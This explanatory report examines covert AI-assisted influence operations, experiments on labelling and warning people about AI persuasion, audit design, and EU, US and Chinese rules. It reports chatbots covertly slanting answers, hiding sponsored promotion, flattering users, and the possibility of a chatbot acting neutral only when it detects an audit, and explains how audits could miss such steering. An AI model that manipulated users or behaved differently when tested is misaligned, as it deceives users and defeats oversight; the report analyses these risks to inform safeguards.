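Covert operators usually use chatbots to write posts for fake accounts and websites, rather than trying to change the chatbots' answers. The best accounts of this come from OpenAI, which bans such users and publishes what it finds. It rates most operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 for activity that stays on one platform to 6 for the greatest impact. The table covers operations described in three OpenAI reports from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

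| Operation | Audience OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | One post with over 150,000 views | High 3 |
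| Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | At most 108 views for a meme found on one art site | Not rated |
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Little or no visible response | 1 |
| Russian-run promotion of a fake think tank | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |

Fluent text did not bring an audience by itself. For Rybar, one prompt produced a batch of seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI reasonably attributes the difference in views to the size of the account rather than the use of AI. The African operation reached readers by placing articles on real news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does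 not appear to exist.

The scale measures how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it, and some operators were not trying to persuade anyone. The ChatGPT user behind the plan against Takaichi had links to Chinese law enforcement and described a much larger effort to silence critics. The user claimed operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm this, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. If the claim is true, the operation limited what others could read from Hui without changing anyone's mind.

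OpenAI has its own interests in these reports. In June 2026, it accused Chinese operators of exploiting American worries about data centres, which the company needs for its business. It acknowledged that those worries were genuine and that the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion. Companies may be tempted to dismiss a complaint as false because fake accounts repeat it, even when the complaint is valid.

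### Why the known cases are a biased sample

People noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa because Grok made them in public replies about unrelated subjects like baseball. If the instruction had applied only to private chats and only to questions about South Africa, many users would have assumed the answers were Grok's ordinary view.

OpenAI caught operators who typed their plans into ChatGPT. When a user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, it refused, but the operators apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot see the models' output.

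Suppose there are 80 careless operations and 20 careful ones. If investigators catch half of the careless ones and one in 20 of the careful ones, the public will hear about 40 careless operations and a single careful one. Careful operations would be 20% of all operations but only about 2% of the known ones. The small audiences in OpenAI's reports may therefore reflect which operators get caught more than what AI-written propaganda can achieve.

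But undetected operations may be ineffective. A fake campaign that reached millions on social media would attract journalists and platform investigators, so the largest operations may be easier to find than the smallest. Persuasion gentle enough to escape notice may also be weak, as the covert chatbot's was in the eight-week trial on basic income.

That reassurance applies less to a chatbot's private answers, because outsiders cannot see how many people received them. Most users may not notice a slant, as in the shopping experiment, and audits could miss one that a chatbot shows only to certain users. Models can often recognize a researcher's questions by their format, so an operator could tell a chatbot to be neutral whenever a question looks like a test.

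## Tests of safeguards and the rules in force

If audits can miss a slant, it matters whether people can protect themselves. The simplest safeguard is to label AI-written text.

### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The effects of messages labelled as AI-written and unlabelled messages differed by only 0.1 points, although nearly everyone believed the label. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust, so a plainer label might reduce persuasion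 slightly more.

Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims made with AI-generated images by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a picture is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument, such as one for paying athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive about them in the *Science* experiments. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specific position,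 use facts and evidence, and hide its goal.

The chatbot moved people 12.6 points when they saw no notice, 13.1 when they saw the label and 6.3 when they saw its instructions. The label added little because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People who had seen the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a campaign had told its chatbot to conceal its purpose may have been enough to put people off.

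That safeguard depends on the operator disclosing its instructions honestly, whereas anyone can give a general warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences explaining that someone can prompt a language model to persuade and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on people's political views by an average of 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. People's general trust in AI did not clearly fall.

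The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics. In points, the warnings reduced the average shift of 8.4 by about 2, or roughly a quarter. The two results can differ because the chatbots moved people much further on some topics than on others. The warnings clearly helped, but the size of their effect is less certain than "about half" suggests. People read them just before the conversation, so the experiments do not show whether a lesson at school would still protect someone years later.

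A warning can also make people less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds without deceiving them. Some people first read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added true facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans with Nancy Pelosi.

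The stronger warning reduced the change in belief by 28% and the milder one by 23%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those given the stronger one. People who were warned wrote and argued more, but their arguments helped them keep a view that economists consider wrong. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore make supporters harder to correct, whether or not the accusation is fair.

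Teaching people how the technology works might make them more discerning. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 274 American participants. Some played a language model going through its stages of training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while favouring some of them.

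The tutorial lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%, which would cut a success rate of 50% to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, and success rates were lower for both the charity and the dubious request. People who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more ethical than people who had not, even though it was promoting certain hotels. Knowing how training works evidently does not guarantee that people will notice when a chatbot is steering them.

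### Why warnings fail with writing suggestions

Warnings made no difference in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with, whereas someone warned in a conversation can argue back. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's did so more when they had a reason for suspicion.

But the bookselling chatbot also held conversations, and a warning with labels did little to reduce its success, perhaps because shoppers could hardly argue about novels they had never heard of. Warnings may work best when people know enough about a subject to argue. If so, they would protect a voter discussing abortion better than one choosing between two unknown judges. This is an inference from experiments that differed in many other ways. A direct test would give people the same warning before an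 argument, a writing task and a request for advice.

### What outside audits could catch

A good audit could expose steering for all users, whereas warnings leave each user to guard against it. Whether an audit catches steering depends partly on timing. If someone changes a chatbot's instructions for six hours, roughly as happened with Grok in May 2025, an auditor who tests the chatbot once a week at a random time has about a 4% chance (6 ÷ 168) of testing it during those hours. Software that asks the same questions every hour would catch the change.

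Targeted steering is harder to find. If an operator slants answers for 1% of users, an auditor with 100 accounts that resemble random users has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of having at least one account targeted. The auditor must then notice that this account's answers differ from the rest. New accounts with no history may not resemble real users, so auditors would also need volunteers to donate their conversations.

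Averaging can also hide steering. The covert chatbot in the eight-week trial argued against each person's view of basic income. An auditor who averaged its answers to supporters and opponents could have found it balanced even though it was steering both groups. Comparing what the chatbot tells people with different views would be a better test. Sycophancy also makes answers differ between users, but it shifts them toward each user's own view.

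An auditor with access to the company's records could examine more than the AI's answers. A log of changes to the system prompt would show who edited it and when, and training records would show what the company told the people who rated answers. This access would be most useful for detecting a slant that builds up slowly, because outsiders have no clean earlier version to compare it with. Companies are unlikely to give critics this access unless a law or a large customer requires it.

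### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, says they should not pursue an agenda of their own. It counts both psychological manipulation and leaving out relevant viewpoints as steering users. Models should take an objective point of view by default, but businesses that build on them can change this.

The 2025 versions also prohibit helping with political manipulation that targets particular groups or runs on a large scale, while allowing general persuasive writing. This is a sensible line for limiting abuse, but tailoring added little to persuasion in the experiments, so a generic message full of facts may be allowed and still be almost as persuasive as a tailored one.

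Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and use neutral wording instead of loaded terms. It should not normally volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should state clear evidence plainly even when some people will dislike it. It should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves. The constitution treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

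Critics can use these documents to hold a company to its own standard, but the documents do not show how its models behave. The *Model Spec* already included an instruction against sycophancy when OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

The companies also publish frameworks for the most severe risks, and these treat persuasion differently. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* listed persuasion among four dangers that the company would measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 version removed it from that list. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through the *Model Spec*, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

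Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The addition covers models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A modest political slant would probably fall well below that level, even if it reached millions of people.

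OpenAI could drop persuasion from its list because the framework was voluntary. The EU has since addressed the subject in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code and make the most advanced models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act, its main law on the technology, has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

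- Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers widened the original proposal so that a harmful effect is enough, even if the distortion is unintentional. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

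The harm condition probably excludes much of what the experiments measured. The chatbot that hid its promotion of sponsored books was deceptive and changed what people chose, but a disappointing e-book is unlikely to count as a significant harm. Tricking a patient into giving up a needed medicine would much more clearly qualify. Slanted answers about an election are harder to classify, because each voter may lose very little even if the combined effect changes who governs. The Act's explanation of the ban emphasises harm to people's health and finances. The ban also concerns decisions, so it may not cover a chatbot that changes people's beliefs without changing what they do.

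Manipulation is also difficult to prove. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An official can often recognise such an image by looking at it. To prove manipulation, the official must connect a technique to a distorted decision and that decision to a harm, and the conversation alone may not show either link.

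The Act's disclosure duties apply more widely. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

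The EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Many newspaper articles written with AI would therefore need no label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that telling users a chatbot is AI will barely reduce its influence, though people may still have a right to know. They propose also disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions. EU rules already require political advertisements to name their sponsors, but those rules do not cover chatbots.

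The AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties would apply to a campaign's persuasion chatbot, but probably not to a general assistant that happens to answer a question about candidates.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no comparable ban on manipulation by chatbots. Its main federal rule on political slant is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. Under it, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Being truthful includes acknowledging uncertainty. To meet the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

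The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. Supporters can argue that a government is entitled to refuse products that distort facts for any cause, and critics can answer that citing only one side's ideas as an example is already taking a position on what neutral means.

The order applies to federal purchases, but a company may find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than keep a separate version for the government. If so, the government could influence what the public hears without regulating it. The order does let companies comply with part of the neutrality rule in a less intrusive way, by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

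A law requiring all chatbots to be neutral would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that the government may not force private speakers to present what it considers a better balance of views. It is less clear how much protection a chatbot's own words have, since that case concerned platforms' choices about people's posts. The government has more freedom to set requirements for chatbots it buys, though a court might object if it used a contract to control what a company tells everyone else.

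China regulates AI services' answers directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or that damages the country's image, and they require companies to make answers more accurate and reliable. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

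A 2024 technical document set numerical thresholds for these duties. In tests, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The second list had to include questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore could not pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question, which may be one reason Chinese models have moved from refusing questions to reframing them.

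China's rules have much more force than the American ones. A company that breaks them can lose its right to operate in China, whereas a company can decline to sell to the US government and still serve the public. But both governments ask for accuracy and also specify ideas that a model should avoid, so demanding truthful AI does not by itself protect against political control.

### Who decides what is neutral

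If a rule requires answers to be neutral or truthful, someone must judge whether they are. Suppose a user asks whether a tax reform helped the poor. One economist measures income after one year, another measures employment after ten years, and they disagree. If a regulator can fine a company for the "biased" answer, the company will learn which economist the regulator prefers. This is the danger Sacks describes, and it can arise even if the regulator is not corrupt.

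The problem remains if the matter is left to companies, because a private owner can change a chatbot's answers without a vote or a public hearing. Voters can at least remove a government where elections are free. Customers can leave a company more quickly, but only if they notice that its chatbot's answers are slanted. The practical question is how to limit this power, whoever holds it.

A transparency law would not need an official definition of truth. It could require operators to disclose any instruction to promote a candidate, product or policy, and punish them for hiding it. An inspector would only have to establish whether the instruction existed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since an operator could lie. But disclosures would reveal little about a slant that comes from training data, because no instruction would mention it.

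Choice between models also limits any single owner's influence, but not the errors that most models share. It could divide people if conservatives and progressives each choose a chatbot that agrees with them. That would not give anyone control over public opinion as a whole, but it would make it harder for people to argue from the same facts.

Independent audits could combine several standards. One auditor might test whether a chatbot gives equal help to both political parties, another might check its factual claims, and a third might ask users from each party to rate it. A chatbot that corrects a false claim about vaccines could pass the second test and fail the third, and readers of the audits could see why. But if a government made one of these scores a condition for selling a chatbot, whoever designed that test would have the power over public discourse that the audits were meant to limit.

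Rules about truth are least dangerous when they cover questions that a public record can settle. A court can check whether a chatbot gave voters the wrong election date, for example, without having to decide which party is right about taxes.
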